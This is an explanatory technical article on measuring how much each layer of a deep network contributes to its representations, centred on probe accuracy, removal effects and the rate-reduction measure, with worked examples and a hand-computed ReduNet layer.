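# Measuring What Each Layer of a Deep Network Contributes to Its Learned Representations

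## What it means for a layer to contribute to a representation

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It does this in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another, and the lists in between are the network's internal representations of the input. For a photograph, the first list holds the brightness of every pixel. No simple rule can turn that list into the word "cat", but a very simple rule can get the word from the last list. Measuring a layer's contribution means finding out how much of that change happens at the layer and what kind of change it is.

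Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) point out in their textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, that engineers arrived at most modern network designs through years of trial and error, and that it is not clear what mathematical function each layer performs. Measuring each layer's contribution would help people understand a given network and decide how many layers it needs. It would also let researchers test a theory of what layers do, since a theory that specifies what every layer does predicts a pattern in the measurements.

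### Layers, weights and training

The simplest kind of layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result. A popular choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without the nonlinear function, a hundred layers could compute only what a single linear layer can, because multiplying by several matrices in a row is the same as multiplying by one matrix.

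The weights start out random, and training sets them. Someone first picks a training loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs on a set of examples are bad. For sorting images into classes the usual choice is cross-entropy. The network outputs a probability for each class, and the loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images, where $p$ is the probability on the correct class. An image with $p = 1$ adds nothing, one with $p = 0.5$ adds about 0.69, and the penalty grows without limit as $p$ falls towards zero. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. A procedure known as backpropagation works out the gradient, meaning how much the loss would change for a slight change in each weight, and every weight moves a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

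$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step.

For each input, layer $\ell$ outputs a list of numbers called a feature vector, whose entries are features. The representation at layer $\ell$ is the matrix $Z_\ell$ whose columns are the feature vectors for many inputs. With 1,000 images and 128 features per image, it has 128 rows and 1,000 columns. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, each column corresponds to a token (such as a word fragment or an image patch) rather than a whole input. $Z_0$ is the input data, and layer $\ell$ computes $Z_\ell$ from $Z_{\ell-1}$. Some authors, including Buchanan and colleagues, instead number a representation by the layer it enters.

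The matrix matters because most questions about features concern many inputs at once. For example, determining whether cats and dogs form separate groups requires comparing the vectors of many cats and dogs.

### Skip connections and the residual stream

Adding layers beyond a certain point used to make networks worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The 34-layer network got 28.5% of the validation images wrong, compared with 27.9% for the 18-layer network. It also did worse on the training images, so overfitting could not be the cause. A 34-layer network could match the 18-layer one by copying its layers and having the other 16 pass their input through unchanged, but training did not find a solution that good.

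Their remedy was to have each small block of layers compute a correction to its input instead of a whole new list. A block with input $x$ outputs

$$y = x + F(x),$$

where $F$ is the part with the weights, and the path that carries $x$ around $F$ is a skip connection. Such a block can leave its input nearly alone simply by having weights near zero. With skip connections the 34-layer network's error came down to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network stayed at 27.9%.

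Kaiming He and colleagues compared residual networks of 20, 56 and 110 layers and found that layers in the deeper networks had smaller responses, meaning that each layer tended to modify the signal less. A small contribution from one layer may therefore mean only that the computation is spread over many layers.

Transformers have skip connections throughout. A typical layer has two parts, an attention part that moves information between tokens and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each token separately, and both add their output to what was already there. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write this as

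$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l,$$

where $h_l$ enters layer $l$, $a_l$ is the output of attention and $m_l$ that of the MLP. Apply the equation repeatedly and $h$ at any depth turns out to be the original vector for the token plus everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They think of it as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own: each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. So a layer can add something that has no use at the next layer and matters only twenty layers on.

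Csordás and colleagues define a layer's contribution as $h_{l+1} - h_l$, the vector the layer adds. This is the most literal meaning of "contribution", and anyone who can run the model can compute it. But the vector's length measures only how far the layer moved the features, not whether the move was useful.

### Three questions about one layer

A state measure describes the representation as it leaves a given layer. For layer 7 of a network, it is any number $S(Z_7)$ computed from the representation at that layer. A common state measure is probe accuracy. A researcher freezes the network, trains a small classifier (the probe) on the features of layer 7 alone, and counts how often the probe is right. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many locations, because they measure the model without influencing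 it.

We can also measure how layer 7 changed the representation by its layer gain, $S(Z_7) - S(Z_6)$. The gains of all $L$ layers add up to $S(Z_L) - S(Z_0)$ because the middle terms cancel, so they divide the total change in $S$ among the layers. A different choice of $S$ will generally divide the change differently.

Finally, layer 7's contribution can mean its removal effect, which is the change in the network's output or loss when someone skips the layer (feeding $Z_6$ straight into layer 8), replaces it or alters it. This effect depends on the later layers as much as on layer 7, and removal effects need not add up to any particular total.

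A network small enough to check by hand shows how much the answers can differ. It takes a pair of bits $(x_1, x_2)$ and tells whether they differ. Layer 1 is linear and computes $(x_1 - x_2,\; x_2 - x_1)$. Layer 2 applies the ReLU. A fixed readout then adds the two numbers and answers "different" if the sum is above ½.

| Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
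| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | same |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | same |
| (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 | different |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | different |

The network classifies all four inputs correctly. A linear probe draws a straight line through the feature space and assigns one class to each side. On the raw input, the best line gets three of the four cases right, or 75%. After layer 1, the points all lie along one line, with both "same" inputs in the middle and a "different" input at either end, and the best probe still gets 75%. After layer 2, it gets 100%. By probe accuracy, layer 1 adds nothing and layer 2 adds all 25 percentage points.

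However, skipping layer 1 lowers accuracy to 75%. The ReLU leaves the bits unchanged, the readout adds them, and the network outputs "different" for (1, 1). Retraining the readout would not restore the accuracy, because it would again receive the raw input. Layer 1 had mapped the two "same" inputs to a single point, with the other two inputs on opposite sides of it, which is the arrangement the ReLU needs. A linear probe cannot detect this change, but another state measure would, since the distance between the two "same" inputs falls from about 1.4 to zero at layer 1.

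A layer can also have a positive gain but no removal effect. In the original network, skipping layer 2 reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%, because $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ always sum to zero and the answer is always "same". Adding a third layer that applies the ReLU again changes nothing, because no negative numbers are left. But if layer 2 is then skipped, layer 3 applies the same ReLU and accuracy stays at 100%. Layer 2 still has a gain of 25 percentage points, but its removal effect has dropped from 50 points to zero.

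Trained networks have steps that resemble layer 1. Alain and Bengio put probes at every stage of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. After training, the probes' test error improved at every stage except one, a linear step before its nonlinearity, where there was a minor kink. In principle, a linear step cannot improve the best linear probe, because the probe could have included the same matrix in its own weights.

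*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) describes a snowball effect in language models, in which a layer makes a subtle change to its input and later layers amplify it. For example, layer 16 of OLMo scores very low on a measure of change based on cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way), but removing the layer still does substantial damage to the model.

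We also need a baseline to tell whether a gain was learned. Alain and Bengio probed their digit network before training, when all its weights were random, and the probe error still fell from 8% to 2% through the layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. The architecture alone produced that improvement. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares each pretrained layer with a random layer that receives the same small patches of input. Its state measure is how well one can recover those patches from the layer's output. Training raises or lowers this measure by different amounts in different models.

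### Training loss and layer objective

Cross-entropy loss depends on the features at an intermediate layer only through the network's final output. Alain and Bengio note that the loss directly pushes the last layer to make its features linearly separable, and that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. The loss can also fall while some layers contribute nothing useful. In one test, they added a skip connection around the first half of a deliberately excessive 128-layer network. The network became trainable, but probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers.

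A layer objective is a quantity that, according to some theory or design, each layer improves as data passes forward through the network. It can differ from the training loss, which is used to set the weights and has no role after training. The layer objective concerns the features, and one can evaluate it every time the network runs, with the weights fixed. For example, a researcher can train an image classifier on cross-entropy, then compute some other quantity at every layer and see whether it rises. If it does, that is a finding about the trained network, because training did not explicitly optimize that quantity.

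Some networks have a layer objective by design. In *ReduNet* (2021), each layer imitates one step of gradient ascent on the objective, and its weights are calculated directly from the training data, without a separate training loss. In the transformer CRATE, which Buchanan and colleagues derive in their textbook, the objective determines the form of each layer, but backpropagation on a training loss sets the weights. They describe this as a separation between forward "optimization" and backward "learning". Weights that lower the loss need not make every layer improve the objective, so whether they do needs to be tested.

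### The proposal to monitor every layer

The objective in both designs is a form of rate reduction. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020) proposed rate reduction in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* as a measure of how good a representation is. It is roughly the number of bits saved by encoding each class of features separately instead of all together. They criticized cross-entropy partly because it leaves unclear how far the intermediate features capture the structure of the data.

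In their own experiments, they used rate reduction as a training loss. They trained an 18-layer residual network to maximise it on the final features and plotted its value over the course of training. Only the paper's conclusion mentions the other use. It suggests that later work could monitor "the amount of rate reduction ΔR gained through every layer", which is a layer gain with rate reduction as the state measure.

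An earlier footnote had already included features from different layers of one network among the representations one might compare. Rate reduction increases when all the features are scaled up, so the features need a common scale before layers are compared. Otherwise, a layer could show a gain merely by doubling its input.

Four months later, *Deep Networks from the Principle of Rate Reduction* (Chan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) went beyond monitoring by deriving a network in which every layer is one step of gradient ascent on rate reduction.

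## How rate reduction is computed at a layer

Computing rate reduction at a layer requires the feature matrix $Z_\ell$, a label for each column and a chosen precision ε. The formula comes from lossy coding, the part of information theory that studies how few bits can describe data when small errors are acceptable.

### From entropy to the coding rate

Entropy is the usual measure of how many bits a random quantity needs. For a quantity with finitely many possible values, it is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability of the value that occurs. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Features are real numbers, and an exact real number can take infinitely many bits, so information theory has a second version that uses a probability density. For a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it equals

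$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big((2\pi e)^d \det\Sigma\big).$$

This version fails for features that lie in a subspace, meaning a line or plane through the origin, or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Suppose a layer outputs 128 features, but all the vectors lie in a 10-dimensional subspace. They have no variance in the other 118 directions, so $\det\Sigma$ is zero and $h$ is minus infinity. If they filled a 100-dimensional subspace, $h$ would also be minus infinity, even though describing a position there takes far more bits. We should expect such cases with images. *ReduNet* cites an estimate that the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, lie close to a curved surface of about 35 dimensions, although each picture consists of 3,072 numbers.

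Allowing a small error solves the problem. The rate distortion of a random vector is the smallest average number of bits needed to recover it to within a set error. It stays finite for features in a subspace, but it is hard to compute for most distributions, and researchers normally have a finite set of vectors whose distribution is unknown. *Segmentation of Multivariate Mixed Data via Lossy Data Coding and Compression* (Ma, Derksen and colleagues, 2006) derives a formula for this situation by counting how many small balls fit into the region the vectors occupy.

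Let $Z$ have $m$ columns of $d$ features each, with mean zero. The derivation has four steps:

1. Allow each vector an average squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, which is $\varepsilon^2/d$ per feature. Model this error as Gaussian noise of variance $\varepsilon^2/d$ on every feature.
2. The vectors with noise then have the covariance matrix $\frac{\varepsilon^2}{d}I + \frac{1}{m}ZZ^\top$, where $I$ is the $d \times d$ identity matrix and $Z^\top$ is the transpose of $Z$.
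3. The volume of the region they fill is proportional to the square root of that matrix's determinant. The volume of one noise ball is proportional to the square root of $\det(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{d}I)$.
4. Divide the first volume by the second to get the approximate number of balls of radius ε that fit in the region. To locate a vector to within ε, it is enough to give the number of its ball, which takes the logarithm of the count.

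The result is the coding rate, in bits per vector if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is natural:

$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Big(I + \frac{d}{m\varepsilon^2}ZZ^\top\Big).$$

The formula is easier to read one direction at a time. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ be the eigenvalues of $\frac{1}{m}ZZ^\top$, which are the variances of the features along $d$ perpendicular directions. Then

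$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\Big(1 + \frac{d\lambda_i}{\varepsilon^2}\Big).$$

A direction with no variance adds nothing to $R$, so $R$ stays finite even when the features lie in a subspace. A direction adds half a bit if its variance equals the noise variance, 1 bit if its variance is 3 times the noise variance, and 2 bits if it is 15 times. Spreading the features into a new direction therefore tends to raise $R$ more than spreading them further along one they already occupy.

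Ma and colleagues also derived the formula without assuming a Gaussian distribution. They factored the matrix into a set of directions and the coordinates of each vector along them, then counted the bits needed to store both. The total is at most $(m+d)R$ bits for any finite set of vectors that span a subspace, with $mR$ bits for the vectors and $dR$ for the directions. Yu and colleagues use only $R$, the number of bits per vector, which is reasonable when $m$ is much larger than $d$. With 1,000 vectors of 128 features, the omitted $dR$ bits would add 12.8% to $mR$.

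### The class coding rate and the layer gain

Now suppose the columns belong to $k$ classes. Class $j$ has $m_j$ columns, and $Z^{(j)}$ is the matrix of those columns alone. The class coding rate is the average number of bits per vector when each class has its own code:

$$R_c(Z) = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{m_j}{m}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Big(I + \frac{d}{m_j\varepsilon^2}Z^{(j)}Z^{(j)\top}\Big).$$

Rate reduction is the difference,

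$$\Delta R(Z) = R(Z) - R_c(Z).$$

ΔR is never negative, and it is zero when the matrix $\frac{1}{m_j}Z^{(j)}Z^{(j)\top}$ is the same for every class, because coding the classes separately then saves nothing. If each class keeps its own shape and only the angles between classes change, ΔR is largest when every class is at right angles to all the others.

The layer gain of layer $\ell$ is

$$g_\ell = \Delta R(Z_\ell) - \Delta R(Z_{\ell-1}),$$

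with the same inputs, labels and precision on both sides. As with any state measure, the gains add up to the total change. A layer can have a positive gain because the features as a whole spread out ($R$ rises) or because the classes become more compact ($R_c$ falls), so it helps to plot both rates beside their difference.

### A worked example and the problem of scale

This example uses four feature vectors of length 1 in two dimensions, so $d=2$ and $m=4$. Both vectors of class A are (1, 0). The two vectors of class B are identical to each other and point 45° away from those of class A. The calculation uses $\varepsilon^2 = 0.5$ and natural logarithms.

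The factor $d/(m\varepsilon^2)$ is then 1, and

$$I + ZZ^\top = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

which has determinant 7, so $R = \frac{1}{2}\ln 7$. For a single class the factor is $2/(2 \times 0.5) = 2$, and the determinant is 5 for each class. Hence $R_c = \frac{1}{2}\ln 5$ and $\Delta R = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{7}{5} = 0.168$ nats.

Suppose the next layer rotates class B until it is at right angles to class A. The determinant for the whole set rises to 9, and the classes stay as compact as before. ΔR becomes $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{9}{5} = 0.294$, and the layer gain is 0.126. The table also shows two other changes the layer could have made.

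| Features after the layer | $R$ | $R_c$ | ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° apart, length 1 (no change) | 0.973 | 0.805 | 0.168 |
| 90° apart, length 1 | 1.099 | 0.805 | 0.294 |
| 45° apart, length 2 | 1.946 | 1.417 | 0.529 |
| 180° apart, length 1 | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0 |

Doubling the length of every vector without changing its direction raises the rate reduction by 0.361, to $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{49}{17} = 0.529$. This gain is almost three times the gain from making the classes orthogonal, even though doubling does nothing to separate them. The features grew while the permitted error stayed the same size, so more balls fit in the region. Comparing layers therefore requires putting their features on a common scale, especially in a residual stream, where vectors can grow with depth.

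Yu and colleagues give two ways to normalise the features. One divides each feature vector by its length. The other rescales each class so that the squared entries of $Z^{(j)}$ sum to $m_j$, which preserves differences in length within a class. Both discard some information about length, which may matter because a layer that only changes lengths may have useful effects on later layers.

The last row of the table shows another limit of ΔR, which is zero when class B points in exactly the opposite direction to class A, even though a linear probe would separate the classes perfectly. The vectors $v$ and $-v$ contribute the same matrix $vv^\top$, so ΔR depends on which lines and planes the classes occupy, not on which side of the origin they lie.

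The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. In the previous section's network for telling whether two bits differ, the whole gain in probe accuracy came from the ReLU. To compute ΔR for this network, we keep $\varepsilon^2 = 0.5$ and rescale the four vectors together so that their squared lengths sum to 4, because some vectors are zero and cannot have length 1. ΔR is 0.088 for the raw bits, 0.255 after the linear layer and 0.294 after the ReLU. Most of the gain in ΔR comes from the linear layer, which brings the two "same" inputs together. Without the rescaling, the ReLU's gain would be −0.112 instead of +0.039, because the ReLU halves the total squared length.

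### Which representation has the highest rate reduction

Yu and colleagues proved what the features look like when ΔR is as large as possible. They hold the labels and ε fixed, scale each class so that its squared entries sum to $m_j$, and let class $j$ occupy at most $d_j$ dimensions. The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature space has room for all the classes: $d \ge d_1 + \dots + d_k$.
- The precision is fine enough: $\varepsilon^4 < \frac{m_j}{m}\cdot\frac{d^2}{d_j^2}$ for every class.

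At the maximum, the subspaces of different classes are then orthogonal, and each class fills all $d_j$ dimensions it may use. Within a class, the variance is either equal in every direction or equal in all but one, where it is smaller. For ten classes of equal size with $d = 128$ and $d_j = 12$, the classes together need 120 of the 128 dimensions, and $\varepsilon^2$ must be below about 3.4. In the worked example, with one dimension per class, the limit on $\varepsilon^2$ is about 1.4, so 0.294 is the highest rate reduction any arrangement could reach.

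The second condition is needed because each class has a fixed total variance. If ε is large, spreading that variance over many directions leaves each one close to the noise level, where it adds little to $R$, and the rate reduction is larger when the variance is concentrated in fewer directions.

In practice nobody knows the right $d_j$ in advance, so *ReduNet* suggests choosing it by experiment. If the space is too small for all the classes, the theorem no longer guarantees orthogonal subspaces, although the classes in *ReduNet*'s experiments still tended to spread as far apart as possible.

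A maximum matters less if gradient steps get stuck before reaching it. *A Global Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the problem that replaces the fixed scale with a penalty on large features. For a suitable range of penalties, every local maximum has orthogonal class subspaces, and the global maxima also use as many dimensions as possible. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a strict saddle, which gradient ascent from a random start can escape. However, the analysis lets each feature vector move freely. A real layer applies one function to all its inputs, so it may be unable to move each vector along its gradient.

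The theorem also shows that a late layer could have a negative gain, meaning a fall in ΔR, while making the classes easier to tell apart. Classifiers trained on cross-entropy often end with nearly identical features within each class, a pattern known as neural collapse. *ReduNet* points out that collapse gives a low coding rate for each class but also for all the features together, so it does not maximise ΔR.

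Simulations by Yu and colleagues show roughly how large this effect is. They generated 1,000 vectors of length 1 in ten classes and computed ΔR for several arrangements, using natural logarithms and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.1$.

| Arrangement | ΔR, $d = 128$ | ΔR, $d = 512$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with random labels | 39.19 | 360.41 |
| Orthogonal classes, 1 dimension each | 20.70 | 26.91 |
| Orthogonal classes, 10 dimensions each | 105.05 | 164.49 |
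| Orthogonal classes, 12 dimensions each ($d=128$) or 50 ($d=512$) | 116.63 | 437.17 |

With 128 features, a layer that shrank each class from twelve dimensions to one would have a gain of about −96 nats, even if the classes stayed orthogonal. Its ΔR would then be lower than that of random vectors with meaningless labels. A high ΔR is evidence that the classes are distinct and internally varied, but ΔR alone does not measure how well a classifier could separate them.

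### Choices that change the result

The random rows also show that ΔR can be misleadingly high when there are too few samples. With about 100 vectors per class and 512 features, each class can span at most about 100 dimensions, and random vectors in so large a space are nearly perpendicular to one another. The classes therefore occupy different subspaces by chance, and ΔR reaches 360 nats, more than the 338 nats for orthogonal classes of 30 dimensions each. With many more samples, the matrices of the random classes would become nearly equal and ΔR would approach zero. One can check for this effect by shuffling the labels, recomputing ΔR at every layer, and comparing the two curves.

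The precision ε has no natural value. Ma and colleagues, who used the coding rate to sort data into groups, let the user vary it to find structure at different scales. In the worked example, turning the classes from 45° to 90° gives a gain of 0.302 nats at $\varepsilon^2 = 0.05$, 0.126 at 0.5 and 0.007 at 5. Even the sign of a gain can depend on ε. Suppose two equal-sized classes of unit vectors lie at right angles in a four-dimensional feature space, and a layer spreads each class evenly from one dimension into two. ΔR rises from 0.511 to 0.588 at $\varepsilon^2 = 0.5$, but falls from 0.059 to 0.041 at $\varepsilon^2 = 4$. A result is much more convincing if it holds over a range of precisions than if it is measured at only one.

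Layers of different width cause another difficulty, because $d$ appears in the formula. Appending two zeros to every vector in the worked example's two orthogonal classes adds no information, but it raises $d$ from 2 to 4 and ΔR from 0.294 to 0.511. The formula spreads the same total permitted error over four features instead of two, so it allows less error in the two features that carry the data. Keeping $\varepsilon^2/d$ constant across layers removes this effect, but wide layers still have an advantage in the theorem, because more dimensions leave room for larger class subspaces. Gains are easiest to interpret between layers of equal width, as in most transformers.

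ΔR measures only the structure that the labels define. A network might separate animals from vehicles early and cats from dogs late, so the two sets of labels would give different curves of ΔR across layers. Splitting a class into smaller groups can never lower ΔR, so values for 10 classes can't be compared with values for 100. Ma and colleagues' grouping method accounts for this by adding the bits needed to record each vector's group, which is 1 bit per vector for two equal classes. In the worked example, separate codes for the orthogonal classes save only 0.42 bits, so the method would have kept the four vectors in one group. ΔR leaves out these added bits, but this doesn't affect comparisons between layers if the labels stay fixed. A related measure, the subspace coding rate of *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), replaces the classes with a set of subspaces and needs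 no labels.

For many networks, the researcher must also decide what each column of $Z$ represents. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image. Suppose it outputs 64 numbers at each point of a 32 × 32 grid. Joining them all into one vector gives 65,536 features per image, far more than the number of images in most experiments. Averaging over the grid leaves 64 features but erases any difference between positions. Treating every position as a column gives 1,024 columns per image, each with the image's label, so a patch of sky behind a cat is labeled "cat". For language models, the researcher similarly chooses between using the last token, an average over tokens, or every token separately. If the method changed partway through the network, the effect of that change would appear as a layer gain.

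Subtracting the mean can also change ΔR. The derivation of $R$ assumes that features have mean zero, but ReLU outputs are never negative, so their mean is zero only if every output is zero. When the mean is not zero, Ma and colleagues subtract it and add a term for the bits needed to describe it. The formula for ΔR in Yu and colleagues has no such step. In the worked example, subtracting the overall mean from the two orthogonal classes places them at opposite ends of a line, and ΔR falls from 0.294 to zero.

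The formula is also an approximation, even for Gaussian data. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple but Accurate Approximation for Multivariate Gaussian Rate-Distortion Function*, compared it with the exact rate-distortion function. The best possible code assigns no bits to directions whose variance is below a threshold, whereas the formula assigns some bits to every direction with any variance. The two agree when the permitted error is small. When the permitted error is as large as the total variance, the exact rate is zero but the formula's is still positive. Their bounds allow $R$ to exceed the exact value by up to 0.347 nats per feature, or about 44 nats for 128 features.

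Subtracting one rate from another cancels only some of this error. In the worked example, the exact function gives a ΔR of 0.094 at 45° and 0.347 at 90°, so the layer gain is 0.252, twice the value from the formula. Both versions show that the layer improved the features, but the ratio between two layers' gains may not mean much unless ε is small.

Computing the determinant takes little work compared with running a large network. The work for a $d \times d$ matrix grows with $d^3$, but $\det(I + cZZ^\top)$ equals $\det(I + cZ^\top Z)$ for any number $c$, and the second matrix is only $m \times m$. With 4,096 features and 1,000 inputs, using the smaller matrix reduces the work by a factor of about 70. The entries of $Z^\top Z$ are inner products of pairs of feature vectors, so ΔR depends only on the vectors' lengths, the angles between them and their labels.

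### Rotation and individual neurons

Rotating all the feature vectors together preserves their lengths and the angles between them. If $U$ is a rotation matrix, then $R(UZ) = R(Z)$, and the same holds for each class, so $\Delta R(UZ) = \Delta R(Z)$.

As a result, ΔR cannot identify what an individual neuron represents. In the earlier example of two orthogonal classes, class A is at (1, 0) and class B is at (0, 1), so the first neuron is active only for class A and the second only for class B. Rotating both classes by 45° moves class A to (0.71, 0.71) and class B to (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron now has the same value for both classes and no longer distinguishes them, but ΔR is still 0.294.

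A layer that only rotates its input therefore has a gain of zero. The rotation may still be important, because a ReLU acts on each feature separately, so rotating its input changes the result. Other linear steps can have a positive gain, because stretching some directions more than others changes angles. The move from 45° to 90° in the worked example is a linear step of this kind. The best linear probe would be equally accurate before and after this step, for the reason Alain and Bengio gave for linear steps in general.

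### Measurements in ordinary networks

Few layer-by-layer curves of ΔR have been published for networks with a standard design and training loss, although Yu and colleagues proposed such monitoring in 2020. Most available plots come from networks designed around some form of ΔR. Two studies of ordinary networks come close to providing such curves.

*Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) concerns networks split between two devices, where the first device compresses the features at the split and sends them to the second. The determinant of the features' covariance matrix increased with the depth of the split in transformers but not in a residual network. The number of bits a trained compressor needed followed the same pattern, and its average correlation with the determinant was 0.96. When ε is small, $R$, the coding rate of all the features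 together, depends mainly on this determinant, so the result suggests that $R$ rises with depth in those transformers. The study does not show whether ΔR also rises, because features can spread out without the classes separating and the study has no counterpart to the class coding rate.

In the other study, *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021) do include the labels. They wanted to predict which layers of a trained network would be worth reusing for a new task. The best choice can depend on how much training data the new task has. When they moved a 34-layer residual network from ImageNet to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, leaving out the top three layers worked best with all the new training data, but only the top two with 50 images per class.

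Their score, TransRate, is the coding rate of a layer's features minus the average coding rate within each class of the new task. It takes one pass through the data and no further training. They tested it on 32 pre-trained models and 16 tasks in all, and report that it works well for choosing between layers as well as between models. This is some evidence that a measure like ΔR tracks something useful even in networks not trained to increase it. The values are not directly comparable with those of Yu and colleagues, because TransRate multiplies $ZZ^\top$ by $1/(m\varepsilon)$ instead of $d/(m\varepsilon^2)$. TransRate also ranks layers by their usefulness for the new task, which may differ from what each layer contributes to the task the network originally learned.

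## Networks built so that each layer raises rate reduction

Chan and colleagues derived ReduNet by applying gradient ascent to the features instead of to weights. Starting from the training data, they moved the features in small steps in the direction that raises ΔR fastest, and each step became a layer. Researchers call this way of designing networks unrolled optimisation. *ReduNet* contains the team's full derivation and tests of the network.

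### From the gradient to a layer

Let $\alpha = d/(m\varepsilon^2)$ and $\alpha_j = d/(m_j\varepsilon^2)$ be the factors inside the coding rates of the whole set and of class $j$, and let $\gamma_j = m_j/m$ be that class's share of the data. Differentiating the log-determinant in $R$ with respect to the features gives

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial Z} = EZ, \qquad E = \alpha\,(I + \alpha ZZ^\top)^{-1}.$$

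The same calculation for one class gives

$$\frac{\partial R_c}{\partial Z^{(j)}} = \gamma_j C_j Z^{(j)}, \qquad C_j = \alpha_j\,(I + \alpha_j Z^{(j)}Z^{(j)\top})^{-1}.$$

Since ΔR is $R - R_c$, the gradient at a feature vector $z$ of class $j$ is $Ez - \gamma_j C_j z$.

Along a direction in which the features have variance $v$, the expansion matrix $E$ multiplies $z$ by $\alpha/(1 + dv/\varepsilon^2)$. This shrinks the part of $z$ in high-variance directions and largely keeps the part in low-variance ones, so adding $Ez$ to $z$ spreads the features into directions they barely occupy. The compression matrix $C_j$ works the same way but uses only the features of class $j$. The product $C_j z$ is mostly the part of $z$ that lies outside that class's subspace, and subtracting it moves $z$ back towards the subspace.

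The gradient formula requires the class of $z$, which nobody knows for a new image. However, $C_j z$ is short when $z$ lies near the subspace of class $j$, so Chan and colleagues use its length to estimate the probability of each class:

$$\hat\pi_j(z) = \frac{\exp(-\lambda\|C_j z\|)}{\sum_i \exp(-\lambda\|C_i z\|)}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the estimate more decisive. The complete layer is

$$z_{\ell+1} = \mathcal{P}\Big[z_\ell + \eta\Big(Ez_\ell - \sum_j \gamma_j\,\hat\pi_j(z_\ell)\,C_j z_\ell\Big)\Big],$$

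where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathcal{P}$ divides a vector by its length. This last operation projects the features back onto the unit sphere, so a layer can't raise ΔR merely by lengthening them. Apart from $\mathcal{P}$, the formula has the form $x + F(x)$ of a residual block. The skip connection comes from taking a step from the current position, and the estimated membership makes the step nonlinear.

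### Computing the weights without backpropagation

Each layer's matrices $E$ and $C_j$ are computed from the training features that enter the layer and their labels. To build the network, one computes the matrices for layer 1 from the data, passes the data through layer 1, computes the matrices for layer 2 from the result, and so on. The designer chooses ε, $\eta$, $\lambda$ and the number of layers. Because every layer has its own objective, the construction needs no signal from later layers.

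The finished network outputs features, which a separate classifier turns into labels. The team used a nearest subspace classifier, which fits a subspace to each class's training features and assigns a new feature vector to the class whose subspace is closest.

Because the weights have a formula, one can also compute the data's statistics from them. Wu, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental Learning via Rate Reduction*, solved the equation for $C_j$ to recover $Z^{(j)}Z^{(j)\top}$, the matrix that describes the shape of class $j$. This let them add new classes to a network without the old images, and they proved that the result is identical to a network built from all the classes at once. They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, adding two digit classes at a time. The final network classified all ten digits with 96.1% accuracy. The best of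 four competing methods, which kept 200 of the old images, reached 70.0%.

### One layer by hand

The two-class example from the previous section has two vectors at (1, 0), two more at 45° to them, and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.5$. Here $\alpha = 1$, $\alpha_j = 2$ and $\gamma_j = \frac{1}{2}$, which gives

$$E = \frac{1}{7}\begin{pmatrix}2 & -1\\ -1 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_A = \begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

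For a class A vector, $Ez$ is (0.286, −0.143) and $\gamma_A C_A z$ is (0.2, 0), so the gradient is (0.086, −0.143). With true labels and a step size of 0.5, the vector moves to (1.043, −0.071). After it is scaled back to length 1, it has turned 3.9° away from class B. The class B vector turns 3.9° the other way, so the angle between the classes grows to 52.8° and ΔR rises from 0.168 to 0.205. All the turning comes from $E$. The vectors within each class are identical, so compression only shortens them, and rescaling to length 1 undoes that.

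Repeating the calculation gives the following gains.

| Layer | Angle after the layer | ΔR | Layer gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 45.0° | 0.168 | |
| 1 | 52.8° | 0.205 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 59.8° | 0.234 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 65.7° | 0.255 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 74.5° | 0.278 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 85.1° | 0.292 | 0.001 |

The highest possible value is 0.294, so later layers have little left to gain.

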